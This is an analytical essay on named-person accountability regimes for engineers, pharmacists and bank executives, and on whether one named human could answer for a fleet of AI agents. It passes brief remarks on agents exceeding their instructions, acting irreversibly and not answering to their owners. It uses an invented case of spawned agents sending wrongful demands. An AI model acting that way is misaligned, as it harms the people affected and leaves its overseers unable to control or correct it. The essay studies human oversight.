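# Named responsible people and fleets of AI agents: engineers, pharmacists, senior managers and the proposal of one accountable human per agent

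## Named responsible people and fleets of AI agents

A named-person regime makes one identified human answerable to a regulator for a defined area of work, much of which other people usually do. Engineers who seal drawings, pharmacists named on a pharmacy's licence and senior managers in British finance all work under such regimes. Several proposals would extend the idea to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. Each agent would have a human-of-record, a named person who authorised what the agent may do and answers for what it does.

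Scale is a problem for the proposals. A bank executive may answer for hundreds of employees, but a regulator can question each of them and the bank can dismiss them. One person can now start a comparable number of agents in an evening and leave them unattended, and all of them may have finished by morning.

### What the regime adds to ordinary law

Employment law already lets an employer discipline or dismiss a worker who does a job badly, and company law makes managers answer to a board and the board to shareholders. *When the music stops* (Oliveira, Walters and Zamil, 2023), which compares how six banking authorities hold executives to account, describes the weakness of this arrangement. A company has little reason to look for the individual at fault unless the company itself suffers, and it may have good reason not to look if an investigation would damage its name. Public authorities are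 unlikely to step in unless there has been a crime.

The largest financial institutions paid around $394 billion in fines between 2009 and 2020. Executives found it easy to agree to fines that shareholders would pay, and individuals could plead ignorance or hide behind a collective decision. According to Mondaq's legal summary *Personal responsibility of directors and senior managers of banks*, a UK parliamentary commission thought in 2013 that collective decisions and extensive delegation had led the regulator to put cases against senior individuals in the "too difficult" box. The commission proposed giving each key responsibility in a bank to a specific person, who would keep it even after delegating the work.

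The main change under a named-person regime is that the responsible person's name is on file before any harm occurs. In an ordinary dispute, the search for that person begins afterward. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, set out the sequence in a 2018 toolkit on misconduct: identify the key responsibilities, allocate them to individuals, then hold those individuals to account. The named person takes on duties, such as supervising staff or keeping records, and sometimes powers, such as the authority to refuse a signature or halt the work. The final element is a personal sanction, which the employer cannot simply absorb as a business expense. In the FSB's view, an employee who faces no such sanction cannot be described as individually accountable.

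The named person's powers are the easiest part to leave out. A regulator can quickly add a name to a register, but only the employer can make sure that colleagues stop when that person tells them to.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a child is hurt at a public swimming pool. A board at the entrance names someone to ring. The duty manager must explain to an inspector why only one lifeguard was on the poolside. The company that runs the pool pays the family compensation, and the head lifeguard, who approved the rota, loses her qualification. Newspapers could call any of the four "responsible for the pool". One person might fill all four roles, but that isn't guaranteed.

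Being the contact requires little more than answering the telephone. Being answerable for an explanation is more demanding, because the person needs enough access to records and staff to give a true account. A person who is liable to pay may not bear the loss, because an employer may reimburse a fine or an insurer may cover it. Oliveira and colleagues found regulators restricting directors' liability insurance for this reason. Nobody else can take on the loss of a licence or a post. Regulators do not always have power over both money and posts. Three of the six authorities in the study could not fine individuals directly, though all six had some mix of warning letters and harsher measures such as removing an executive.

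Guidance on AI agents often goes no further than identifying a contact. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to tie each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. This gives an investigator a place to start, but not necessarily a person with anything to lose. If the link is to another agent, the investigator has to follow the chain upwards to reach a human. The framework does state that organisations and the humans who oversee agents remain accountable, but its suggested division of duties spreads them across executives, product teams, security staff and users instead of assigning them to one named person.

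### Negligence, strict liability and firm liability

Negligence is liability for failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. If a café owner mops the floor without putting out a warning sign and a customer slips, the owner is liable because the fall was easy to foresee and a sign would have cost almost nothing.

Strict liability does not depend on knowledge or carelessness. In many countries, if a toaster leaves the factory with a faulty wire and burns a kitchen, the manufacturer owes compensation even if its inspections were as good as any competitor's.

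Firm liability falls on the organisation, not on one of its members. For example, an Air Canada passenger lost money after the airline's chatbot gave wrong advice about a fare. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024, and the airline had to pay rather than any employee. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the decision as a guide to who answers for automated conduct. Firm liability determines only who pays, so it can be combined with either negligence or strict liability.

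Blycha and colleagues think a deployer (the organisation operating an AI agent) cannot defeat a negligence claim by arguing that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, however it came about, and enough agents have publicly exceeded their instructions and done irreversible things that deployers ought to expect it. Blycha and colleagues are promoting a legal registry for agents, so they have an interest in stressing the gaps in present law, but their foreseeability argument relies on well-established case law. They regard strict liability for deployers as an open question, and worry that it would deter organisations from using agents at all without some practical way to manage and insure the risk.

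### Ten agents in the evening, 300 by morning

There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how far a system acts directly in the world, towards long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction on how to proceed. A program that opens a customer's account, corrects the bill and sends a letter has much more agency than one that predicts which customers will pay late. A fleet is many agents running at once under one person or organisation, and a spawned agent is one that another agent started.

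An invented case shows how these fit together. A billing manager at an electricity supplier has a backlog of disputed accounts. At seven in the evening she starts 10 agents, one for each sales region, tells each to clear its backlog, and goes home. Each agent divides its accounts into 30 batches and starts a new agent for every batch, writing the instructions itself. The 300 new agents read payment histories, correct bills, write to customers and stop. No human watches them or approves individual actions. At eight the next morning the manager finds 10 short reports on her screen. One of the 300 agents has misread a discontinued tariff and sent final demands to 90 households that owed nothing.

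She wrote ten instructions, and software wrote the other 300. Spending five minutes on the record of each spawned agent would take her 25 hours. If each of the 300 had started 30 more, the next layer would have held 9,000 agents, all descended from her ten instructions.

The ten agents split up the backlog. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for agents that hand work to other agents, defines delegation more broadly, to include assigning responsibility and authority. In the billing case, nobody decided which batches were too delicate for an agent to handle alone, or who would answer for them.

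The numbers in the example are ordinary. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, part of the manual for the programming tool Claude Code, describes a command that splits one large change to a piece of software among 5 to 30 subagents. Ten uses at the upper limit make 300. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a later feature that uses tens to hundreds of subagents in a single session. The announcement includes a real overnight run in which agents looked for wasteful copying of data in a software project called Bun and submitted a proposed fix for each case they handled. Those fixes then waited for final review, whereas the electricity supplier's letters had already gone out, and that difference matters more than the number of agents.

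Anthropic's own training material, *Parallel sessions and subagents*, is much more modest about how much one person can follow. It suggests starting with two or three sessions, and sets the practical limit at the number of streams one person can review properly, not the number the software can launch. A session may contain many subagents, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Still, the advice concerns what lawyers and safety researchers would call the span of supervision, the number of workers, sites or machines that one person is responsible for overseeing.

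### Knowledge, power and a sanction tied to conduct

Legal philosophers have long held that it makes sense to hold people answerable only for what they could understand and control. Lacey (2015) traces this idea through the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart back to Aristotle in *Responsibility without consciousness*. On this view, answerability requires the capacity to understand the considerations that bear on an action and to direct one's own behaviour. Hart applied the idea to carelessness as well. Greenberg explains in *What does it say about me* that Hart based responsibility for negligence on the person's capacity to do what the law requires.

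For a fleet, this means that the named person can know what is happening, can change or stop it, and faces a sanction that depends on how well she does so.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask only that overseers know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and the action that would reduce it. The billing manager did not have to read 300 records, but she did have to learn in time to act that final demands were going to people who owed nothing. Some of the necessary information may already be available. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, has a progress view where the user can open any agent in a run and read its instructions, recent actions and result. This view is of little help while the user is asleep, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent's work becomes impractical at scale. Other systems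 may keep poor records. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists uncertainty about which agent acted, or on whose authority, among the hazards of multi-agent systems.

The responsible person must have real power over the agent. Sterz and colleagues rule out anyone who can only observe, or who has only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Fleets make this harder, because stopping an agent may mean stopping everything it started, and Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no methods existed for determining when an agent had created another. The ten AI governance specialists interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) feared agents that keep setting themselves tasks with no clear human owner to hit the "kill switch". Even a recognised owner may have less control than people suppose. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the people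 around the agents tended to treat the owner as the responsible party, but the agents did not reliably behave as if they answered to that owner.

A manager can know about a harm without having the power to prevent it, or the reverse. If she reads a full log at eight in the morning, after the harm is done, she learns of it too late to prevent it. If she has a working stop button but no alarm, she has no reason to press it. If she takes the blame anyway, she is what researchers call a "moral crumple zone", a human who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. People in that position seem to sense it. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight that involved a drone crash, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who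 had one. These feelings are not legal findings, but a regime that relies on people taking their duties seriously has to take them into account.

The sanction is meant to give the named person a motive to take care. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer needs self-control and fitting intentions as well as knowledge and power, and a regulator who cannot inspect intentions can still penalise carelessness. The penalty motivates her only to the extent that what happens to her depends on what she does. If no precaution open to her would have changed the number of wrongful letters, losing her post over them is bad luck, and the next manager learns only to refuse the job. If she keeps her post however little she checks, being named on the register makes her a point of contact but gives her no motive to check.

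Bank regulators in Australia, Singapore and the UK deal with this by asking whether an executive took "reasonable steps" to prevent a failure in her area. The UK test is what someone in that post could reasonably be expected to do. Oliveira and colleagues report that deciding what counts as reasonable is the main difficulty for supervisors in all three countries, even though the executives' subordinates are human and work office hours. Most of the steps anyone could ask of the billing manager would come before seven in the evening: trying one region first, capping the number of spawned agents, and holding every final demand until a person had read it.

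## The engineer of record in law and in decided cases

Engineers have long worked under rules that require most precautions to be taken before anyone uses their work. In the United States, designs for buildings and other structures that could endanger the public usually need a licensed engineer's seal (a personal stamp or its electronic equivalent) before a city will approve them. The engineer who seals a design is the engineer of record and answers for it to a state licensing board, even if other people did most of the drawings and calculations.

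### What the seal asserts

The Missouri statute *Personal seal, how used, effect of* (2005) requires engineers to seal the final documents that they prepared or that others prepared under their "immediate personal supervision". Whoever applies the seal is personally responsible for the contents.

Before sealing engineering documents, an engineer must have had a degree of control over the work that regulators call "responsible charge". The California Code of Regulations, in its section headed *Responsible Charge*, requires the engineer to make, or review and approve, the engineering decisions that could create a hazard to life, health, property or public welfare. These include choosing between alternative designs, selecting materials, and evaluating a manufacturer's methods where they affect the finished structure. When someone else recommends a design standard, the engineer must decide whether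 it applies before adopting it. The engineer can approve a decision by telephone or online, but must do so before anyone carries it out.

California judges responsible charge partly by whether the engineer can answer questions from other engineers licensed in the same field. An engineer who seals a footbridge should be able to explain why she chose that grade of steel and how she arrived at the load on the deck, even if a junior colleague did the calculations. She has to show that she made or approved these choices and knew enough about the project to do so, but she doesn't have to defend them against an opponent.

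The rule expressly separates responsible charge from financial liability. It also excludes rank and office management, so a chief engineer who only sets budgets is not in responsible charge of the designs her department produces.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which has no power over licences, sets a higher standard. Its *Responsible Charge* requires the engineer to take an active part from conception to completion, so checking drawings that others have already prepared is not enough. California allows an engineer to join a project late, as long as she properly reviews the decisions before anyone acts on them.

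California's rule doesn't limit how many projects or offices one engineer may have, unlike some pharmacy rules, which cap the number of people a pharmacist may supervise. The questions limit the number indirectly, because an engineer with three bridges can probably remember the important decisions on each, but with 300 she would be reading about most of those decisions for the first time. A board may not discover this until something prompts it to ask her the questions.

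A board's main power is over the licence. North Carolina's board can restrict an engineer's area of practice, order further education or require a new examination, according to the state transport department's training slides, *Ethics Program 2026* (2026). Missouri's board can suspend or revoke a licence for incompetence, misconduct, gross negligence, fraud or dishonesty, after a separate commission has heard the evidence and found grounds. Engineers can then appeal to the courts, as two did in the Missouri Court of Appeals case *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988).

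### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The hotel had been open for about a year. The walkways, at the second and fourth floors, hung one above the other from the atrium roof and together weighed 142,000 pounds (about 64 tonnes).

Each walkway rested on hollow steel box beams. Vertical rods ran through the beams, and a nut and washer on each rod supported the beam from below. In the original drawings, six long rods ran from the roof through the fourth-floor beams and then the second-floor beams. Havens Steel, the fabricator, had trouble making this arrangement and proposed two sets of rods instead. One set would hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof, and the other would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor beams.

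Suppose each walkway put a load P on each of its connections. With a continuous rod, the nut under the fourth-floor beam carried P, the load from its own walkway, and a nut further down carried the other P. With separate rods, the lower walkway hung from the fourth-floor beam, so the nut beneath that beam had to hold 2P. It is as though two people were hanging from a rope, and the lower one let go and grabbed the other's ankles. The rope carries the same weight as before, but the upper person's grip has to hold twice as much.

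The National Bureau of Standards, in its *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), tested replicas of the beams and pieces of the wreckage. It concluded that the connection failed at no more than 31 percent of the load the city's building code required it to withstand. From the start, the walkways could support little more than their own weight. The original arrangement would also have fallen short of the code, with about 60 percent of the required capacity, but it would have held the estimated 63 people on the walkways that evening.

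Several people had a chance to catch the change. A fabricator turns the engineer's design into shop drawings, which show each piece of steel as the fabricator intends to make it. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect each put a review stamp on the Hyatt's shop drawings.

Little checking backed the structural engineer's stamp. Jack Gillum, president of the engineering firm G.C.E., had put his seal on the structural drawings, and his employee Daniel Duncan ran the project. A G.C.E. technician checking sizes and materials against the design noticed that one rod had become two and raised it with Duncan, who answered that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". Duncan did not work out what the assembled connection would look like, although the firm's procedures called for a detailed check of connections of this type. He told an architect that the new arrangement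 was sound, but the court inferred that he had never done the calculations needed to show this.

The firm had another chance when the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship. The owner and architect directed G.C.E., for an extra fee, to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. G.C.E. checked only the roof steel, but reported that it had also checked the walkways and found them satisfactory.

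### Why relying on the fabricator was no defence

Duncan and Gillum argued that structural engineers customarily left the design of connections like these to the fabricator, and that they had expected Havens to do it. But Havens had read the drawings as showing connections that the engineers had already designed.

The court accepted that an engineer could have a fabricator design a connection if the drawings made this clear. But the engineer remained responsible for whether the connection was strong enough. The court called this duty non-delegable, and no professional custom could override the statute on that point. In practice, the engineers could hand over the drafting, the checking of dimensions and even the design, but they still had to satisfy themselves that the connection was safe.

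Gillum testified that the fabricator's employees were not under his direction, that he had no authority over them, and that he therefore could not accept responsibility for anything they did. The same objection would come naturally to anyone answering for a fleet of agents. Gillum also pointed out that the shop drawings did not exist when he sealed the design. The court rejected both arguments. Under the Missouri statute of the time, a seal on any of the plans made the engineer responsible for the whole engineering project, including later documents, unless he attached a sealed statement disclaiming particular ones, which Gillum had not done.

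Gillum had more control than his testimony suggests, so this is less harsh than it looks. He could not tell Havens's employees how to draw, but his firm received their shop drawings for approval and could refuse it.

The court did not hold Duncan strictly liable. The hearing commission had defined gross negligence as conduct showing "conscious indifference to a professional duty", and the court agreed that this meant more than a mistake. It considered Duncan's conduct as a whole, including the incomplete drawings and the failure to check the walkways, and held that an engineer owes more care when a bad design could do more harm.

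Gillum's position was closer to strict liability, because he answered for Duncan's failures whether or not he was at fault himself. The commission also found him grossly negligent in his own right, because he sealed a drawing without reviewing it or making sure that someone else had. The board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and the court upheld the revocations. It threw out only one finding against Gillum, about the atrium review, because the complaint had not charged him with it.

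The court held that the engineers had breached their duty, at the latest, when the faulty design went into the building with their approval, and that they could have been disciplined even if the walkways had not fallen. The purpose of discipline was to protect the public, so the board did not have to prove that a particular mistake had caused a particular injury.

### Sealing someone else's drawings

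When the Hyatt was built, it was a misdemeanour in Missouri for an engineer to seal plans he had neither prepared nor personally supervised. The ban makes it harder for an engineer to sell a signature on work he knows nothing about. Read literally, it could also stop a conscientious engineer from finishing a job another professional abandoned.

The Supreme Court of Missouri dealt with such a job in *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects* (2008). An architect had designed a warehouse and office, then refused to seal the plans until the builder paid him another $17,000. The builder hired Bruce Bird, an engineer, instead. Bird reviewed the architect's drawings, added structural and storm-water calculations, revised the roof structure and sealed every page. Nobody claimed the plans were substandard, but the board suspended Bird's licence for three years because he had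 not supervised the architect.

The court reversed the decision. It held that an engineer must directly supervise unlicensed people whose work he seals. He may seal another licensed professional's work after reviewing it thoroughly, but is then responsible for all of it. The court added that the engineers in the Hyatt case were at fault for not checking the drawings, not for failing to supervise the people who made them.

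An AI system has no licence. Under the court's reasoning, drawings made by an AI system would be more like those of an unlicensed draughtsman than those of the architect, and an engineer would have to supervise their preparation as well as check the result. An engineer who left an agent to work overnight and sealed its drawings in the morning might not meet that requirement. However, the court did not consider AI, and a future court could decide that a sufficiently thorough check is enough.

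### AI-assisted reports and drawings

Engineering bodies have mostly treated AI as a tool and left responsibility with the person who uses it. The American Society of Civil Engineers says in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that AI "cannot be held accountable". The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, the state licensing board, allows engineers to use AI software, but its *PAO 71 Response* tells them to review the output and leaves them responsible for anything they seal. This guidance doesn't settle how much review is enough.

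NSPE's Board of Ethical Review addressed this in case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer, had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and also had to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had retired. Engineer A used AI to draft the report and an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to produce preliminary plans and specifications.

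Engineer A checked the report's key facts against journal articles, searched for copied wording and edited the text, but gave the plans only a cursory review and made some adjustments for the site. The client thought the report satisfactory, though it read as if two people had written it. The client found misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lacked safety features required by local regulations.

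The ethics board concluded that the report had stayed under Engineer A's direction and control, much as if an intern had written the first draft. It still criticised Engineer A for putting the client's private information into the software without permission and for leaving out technical citations. The board found that using the tool for the plans was not wrong in itself, but that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output. It expected an engineer to set guidelines and constraints for the AI beforehand, question its recommendations and understand the results before accepting them.

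The two halves of the case are hard to compare directly because the plans contained errors and the report apparently did not. The ethics board treated those errors as evidence of a poor review. If the software had happened to produce correct plans, the same cursory review would have been just as careless, but the client would have had nothing to complain about. The opinion is also unclear about disclosure. In the discussion, the board describes the AI's contribution as warranting disclosure, but in the conclusion it finds no obligation to tell the client unless the contract requires it.

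North Carolina's licensing board gave more detail in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Engineers must oversee all the data that goes into the AI, and should review work in progress as well as the final product. They should also keep records of inputs, outputs and validation methods. The most demanding requirement is that engineers be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.

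This is reasonable for a beam calculation, because an engineer who can do one by hand will probably notice when the software gets it badly wrong. It is harder to apply to a design that software has chosen from thousands of alternatives, because the engineer may be able to verify the design without being able to repeat the search. The guidelines do not specify how much of the process an engineer must be able to repeat.

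Florida holds that only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility for engineering work, whatever software helped to produce it. Zana Raybon, executive director of the state's engineering board, warns that stamping drawings without meaningful oversight is a legal and ethical risk. She also asks, without answering, whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced. She thinks Florida's framework was not built for the changes AI and remote work are bringing.

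National bodies have moved slowly. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the licensing boards, writes model laws for states to adopt. In August 2025 it approved a position statement on the responsible use of AI, according to its newsletter, *Licensure Exchange* (2025). The following January, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its engineers in a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). The board pointed out that the statement was not part of Idaho law.

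NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) includes a proposal to revise the model definition of a seal, which would then represent that the professional is in "responsible control" of the sealed document. The wording does not mention AI, and it still ties the engineer's responsibility to a document.

In the autumn of 2026, NSPE's AI workgroup was studying agentic AI, among other kinds, and was still developing guidance and possible policy recommendations, according to the announcement for an October event, NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026). A separate NSPE position statement could cover people who never seal a drawing, because it would hold those who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to the same standards as licensed engineers.

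### Finished documents and continuing conduct

A sealed drawing does nothing until somebody builds from it. Before then, the engineer, a city official or a contractor can find a mistake, and the engineer can withhold approval. The drawing also stays as it was when the engineer approved it. Under the model rules that NCEES was revising in 2026, any alteration to a digitally signed file voids the signature.

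The billing manager's agents left no such interval, so she had no finished batch of letters to approve. The Hyatt engineers had months to do one calculation, and at least two people asked them about it, whereas the manager had gone home and nobody was there to ask.

Some agent work could be reviewed and sealed as an engineer's plans are. The agents on the Bun software project left their fixes for review, much as Havens submitted its shop drawings. The electricity supplier could queue its letters in the same way, but someone would have to read them, and much of the appeal of using 300 agents is that nobody has to. If the manager approved the whole queue after glancing at a few letters, she would be doing what Engineer A did with the plans.

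California's rule lists developing and controlling operating and maintenance procedures among engineering decisions, which suggests another possibility for work that cannot wait. An engineer who approves the operating procedure for a water-treatment plant answers for its safety, even though she does not approve every turn of a valve. A human-of-record could similarly answer for an agent's permissions, its limits and the conditions under which it must stop.

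The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a valve can respond to an instruction in far fewer ways than an agent can. The plant also has human operators, who may notice that the procedure makes no sense on a particular day and call the engineer. Approving an agent's instructions gives much less assurance about what it will do, especially if it writes instructions for others.

The Hyatt case is the closest to holding an engineer responsible for a fleet, since Gillum was responsible for drawings that strangers produced after he had sealed the design. But he could have disclaimed those drawings, and in Missouri each professional on a shared project can seal and take responsibility for a separate part. If the billing manager disclaimed the 300 spawned agents, no other named person could take responsibility for them.

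She would also struggle with California's questions. She could explain why she divided the work by sales region, but if an examiner asked why one agent had applied a discontinued tariff, she would have to check the log.

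## The pharmacist-in-charge in law and in decided cases

Unlike an engineer, who answers for a finished design, a pharmacist-in-charge answers for ongoing work. American states require each pharmacy to name one because staff take deliveries, fill prescriptions and handle addictive drugs every working day, and no single pharmacist can be there for all of it. She answers to the state's pharmacy board for the whole operation, including what other people do on her days off.

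### A name on the licence

The California State Board of Pharmacy's *Ownership, Management, and Control of Pharmacies and Other Regulated Business Entities* requires a pharmacy's licence to show the name of its pharmacist-in-charge. Under the state statute, reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, the board may not issue or renew a licence until it has approved a pharmacist-in-charge. That person is responsible for the pharmacy's compliance with every state and federal law on the practice of pharmacy.

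A regulation in the California State Board of Pharmacy's *Order of Adoption* (2024) requires candidates to take an official course of about an hour. They must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that they have read the main laws on the role. According to the board's *Reminders for New PICs* (2026), a new pharmacist-in-charge has 30 days from starting to complete a self-assessment of the pharmacy's compliance and reconcile its stock of certain closely controlled drugs. She therefore finds out early if any stock was missing when her predecessor left.

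When a pharmacist-in-charge leaves, a California pharmacy has 30 days to tell the board and propose a successor. If it cannot find one with reasonable effort, it may name an interim for up to 120 days, but only a pharmacist who already helps manage the pharmacy every day. The West Virginia Legislature's *Pharmacist-in-charge* allows an interim for 60 days. In New Hampshire, the owner takes over all the post's responsibilities if it falls vacant unexpectedly, according to the N.H. Pharmacy Board's *Pharmacist-in-Charge/Corporate Entity Requirements/Duties*.

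Owners keep some duties even when a pharmacy has a pharmacist-in-charge. A California owner shares responsibility for the drug records and inventory, and must give the pharmacist-in-charge enough authority to make the pharmacy comply with the law. The West Virginia pharmacy board's rule, *Duties and Responsibilities of the Pharmacist-in-Charge*, separates the roles more sharply, making the pharmacist-in-charge responsible for the practice of pharmacy and the owner responsible for all other administrative and operational matters. In New Hampshire, the owner must keep the pharmacy secure when a pharmacist who is working alone takes a lunch break. A technician in California used such breaks to carry out many of the drugs she stole.

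### 216,630 tablets

Andrew Sternberg became pharmacist-in-charge at a Target store in West Hills, California, in 2001. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *Sternberg Case Summary*, which includes the 2015 appeal court opinion, reports that a technician there stole at least 216,630 tablets of Norco, an opioid painkiller, between September 2006 and August 2008. She worked at the pharmacy for only 18 months of that period. The tablets were worth up to $325,000 at retail and up to $1.08 million on the street.

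The technician ordered the drug by telephone, apparently from home, using the pharmacy's account code. She placed about 85 orders of up to 3,000 tablets each and timed the deliveries for days when she was working. The pharmacist on duty usually signed for the delivery and let her unpack it. The technician hid the bottles in the storeroom, destroyed the invoice, and took the bottles to her car in her purse while the pharmacist was on a break.

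The pharmacy did not normally sell Norco. Sternberg signed for about a quarter of the deliveries, but the log he signed showed only how many containers had arrived, and he never checked the invoices against the drugs. His two fellow pharmacists signed for nearly all the rest. The board's *Order Denying Reconsideration* (2012) records two more missed chances. Twice, 3,000 tablets arrived when the technician was away, and the staff simply returned them to the wholesaler. Target's head office also paid all 85 invoices, more than $200,000 in total, without asking why one store was buying so much of a drug it did not normally sell.

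Sternberg discovered the theft by chance, when he found a bottle of Norco while looking through a box of syringes. He left it where it was, saw after lunch that it was gone, and told his supervisor. Target then used hidden cameras to catch the technician.

An administrative law judge proposed a public reprimand for Sternberg. The board thought this inadequate and revoked his licence, but put the revocation on hold and placed him on probation for three years. He had to pay $1,847 in costs and send the board quarterly reports on controlled drugs, though he could continue as a pharmacist-in-charge. In his favour, the board considered his almost 33 years without discipline, his prompt report to Target, the technician's deliberate deception and Target's failure to notice. Target had settled separately, with a $100,000 penalty and five years' probation for the pharmacy.

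### Why ignorance was no defence

Sternberg argued that he could not have broken the record-keeping law without knowing about the thefts. Section 4081 of California's Business and Professions Code requires a pharmacy to keep a current inventory of dangerous drugs. A regulation defines "current inventory" to include "complete accountability" for all the drugs the pharmacy handles. The stolen tablets had passed through the pharmacy without appearing in its inventory.

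The Court of Appeal held that the board did not have to prove knowledge. The parts of section 4081 that require an inventory do not mention knowledge, while another part protects a pharmacist-in-charge from criminal responsibility for an employee's violation that she did not know about. The court reasoned that the legislature could have extended that protection to licensing discipline but had not. It added that licensing discipline is a civil matter meant to protect the public, and it expected strict liability to encourage pharmacists to take precautions.

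Sternberg objected that on this reading a pharmacist would break the law if burglars emptied the shelves overnight and she could not account for every missing drug the next day. The court answered that no burglary had taken place. It also thought it would not be unreasonable to discipline a pharmacist-in-charge who could not tell what burglars had taken, because she has to keep an inventory.

This is less severe than it sounds, because a pharmacist with good records can work out what is missing. She would be at fault under section 4081 for not knowing what the pharmacy had held, rather than for failing to stop the burglars.

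The court applied strict liability only to the two charges about records. Sternberg did not contest two others on appeal, which concerned his supervision of the technician and the three deliveries she herself had signed for. For the remaining two, which were about security, the court looked for precautions that would have worked. It rejected the board's suggestion of locked cabinets because the technician took the bottles before they reached a cabinet. But Sternberg had given her unrestricted use of the ordering code, had not audited the telephone orders, and had not randomly checked deliveries or invoices.

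Sternberg's expert witness testified that pharmacists do not customarily watch technicians unpack deliveries. The court allowed the board to reject this testimony, much as the Missouri court had refused to accept custom as an excuse for the Hyatt engineers.

Sternberg was strictly liable for the records, but he had also been careless, and the board considered his carelessness when it chose the penalty. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how a board would treat a pharmacist who had taken every sensible precaution.

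### Authority over staffing

Sternberg could have restricted the ordering code himself. A pharmacist-in-charge may have much less influence over how many staff the owner employs, and pharmacists' complaints about workload are often about staffing. *AB 1503* (2025), the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's analysis of a bill to renew the California board's powers, acknowledges that policies set at a chain's headquarters may cause violations at a single store.

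California has responded partly by fining the chains. An earlier law allowed penalties of up to $150,000 when a common owner's policy caused or encouraged a violation, and increased penalties for repeated violations. The board told the committee that it had issued 195 citations under this law and that the pharmacies had appealed most of them.

The state has also given the pharmacist-in-charge more control. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *Board of Pharmacy Policy Statement* (2025) explains that the law used to permit her to make staffing decisions. Since January 2026 it has required her to make them, so that fatigue and distraction do not prevent pharmacists from working safely. She also chooses the number of technicians per pharmacist, up to a legal maximum, and nobody else may interfere with her judgement. Any board licensee who undermines her efforts to comply with the law commits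 unprofessional conduct.

If conditions in the pharmacy create an immediate risk of death, illness or irreparable harm, the pharmacist-in-charge or the pharmacist on duty must tell the store's management. If management has not dealt with the problem within 24 hours, the pharmacist must also tell the board. The board's executive officer can then halt the affected work for up to 30 days.

A pharmacist-in-charge who reports someone else's violation may receive a lighter penalty. Section 4306.6, which appears in FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code*, obliges the board to count the report in her favour if she meets four conditions:

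- She did not break pharmacy law herself, directly or indirectly.
- She did not permit or encourage the violation, even through "willful ignorance".
- She reported it to the board as soon as reasonably possible after discovering it.
- She promptly did everything reasonably necessary to stop the violation and put it right.

Sternberg would have had trouble meeting these conditions. The board's decision mentions his report to Target but no report to the board, and the board found that he had broken pharmacy law himself. Even a pharmacist who meets all four conditions can lose her licence, because the report counts only as mitigation.

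### West Virginia's documented notice

West Virginia protects the pharmacist-in-charge much more strongly. When she finds a potential violation, she first tells the owner in person or by email and keeps a record at the pharmacy. If the owner does not act within a reasonable time, she gives written notice. If there is still no action or significant progress, she writes again and sends a copy to the board's chief compliance officer. Once she has given documented notice in this way, the board may not sanction her for the violation, and the owner becomes responsible for it. The West Virginia Board of Pharmacy's *West Virginia PLUS Jurisprudence Module*, a guide to the state's pharmacy law, repeats this guarantee and adds that she can go straight to the board if she thinks it necessary.

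The pharmacist-in-charge in West Virginia also has final approval of the work schedule. An owner who overrides her risks discipline against the pharmacy's permit under the state Board of Pharmacy's rule, *W. Va. Code R. § 15-15-7*.

These rules suit problems that the pharmacist can see but cannot afford to fix, such as a broken alarm or too few staff. They would have done little for Sternberg, who did not know about the thefts and so could not have given notice of them. He could have warned Target that anyone with the code could order drugs from home, but he could have stopped that himself.

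### Pharmacies in other states

Mail-order pharmacies can send drugs to patients in other states. California has long required out-of-state pharmacies that ship to patients in California to hold a California licence, but their pharmacists-in-charge did not need one. The California board could act against the business, but it might have no personal licence to take away from the pharmacist-in-charge.

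Since 1 July 2026, an out-of-state pharmacy applying for or renewing a California licence has had to name a pharmacist on its staff who is licensed in California. The California State Board of Pharmacy's newsletter on the changes, *The Script* (2026), says this pharmacist must have full authority over the pharmacy's compliance with California law, including dispensing, records and staffing. The pharmacist need not be the one who answers to the pharmacy's home state. Two people could therefore answer to different regulators for the same pharmacy, and the new rule does not cover what happens if they disagree about how many staff it needs.

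### How many pharmacies and technicians

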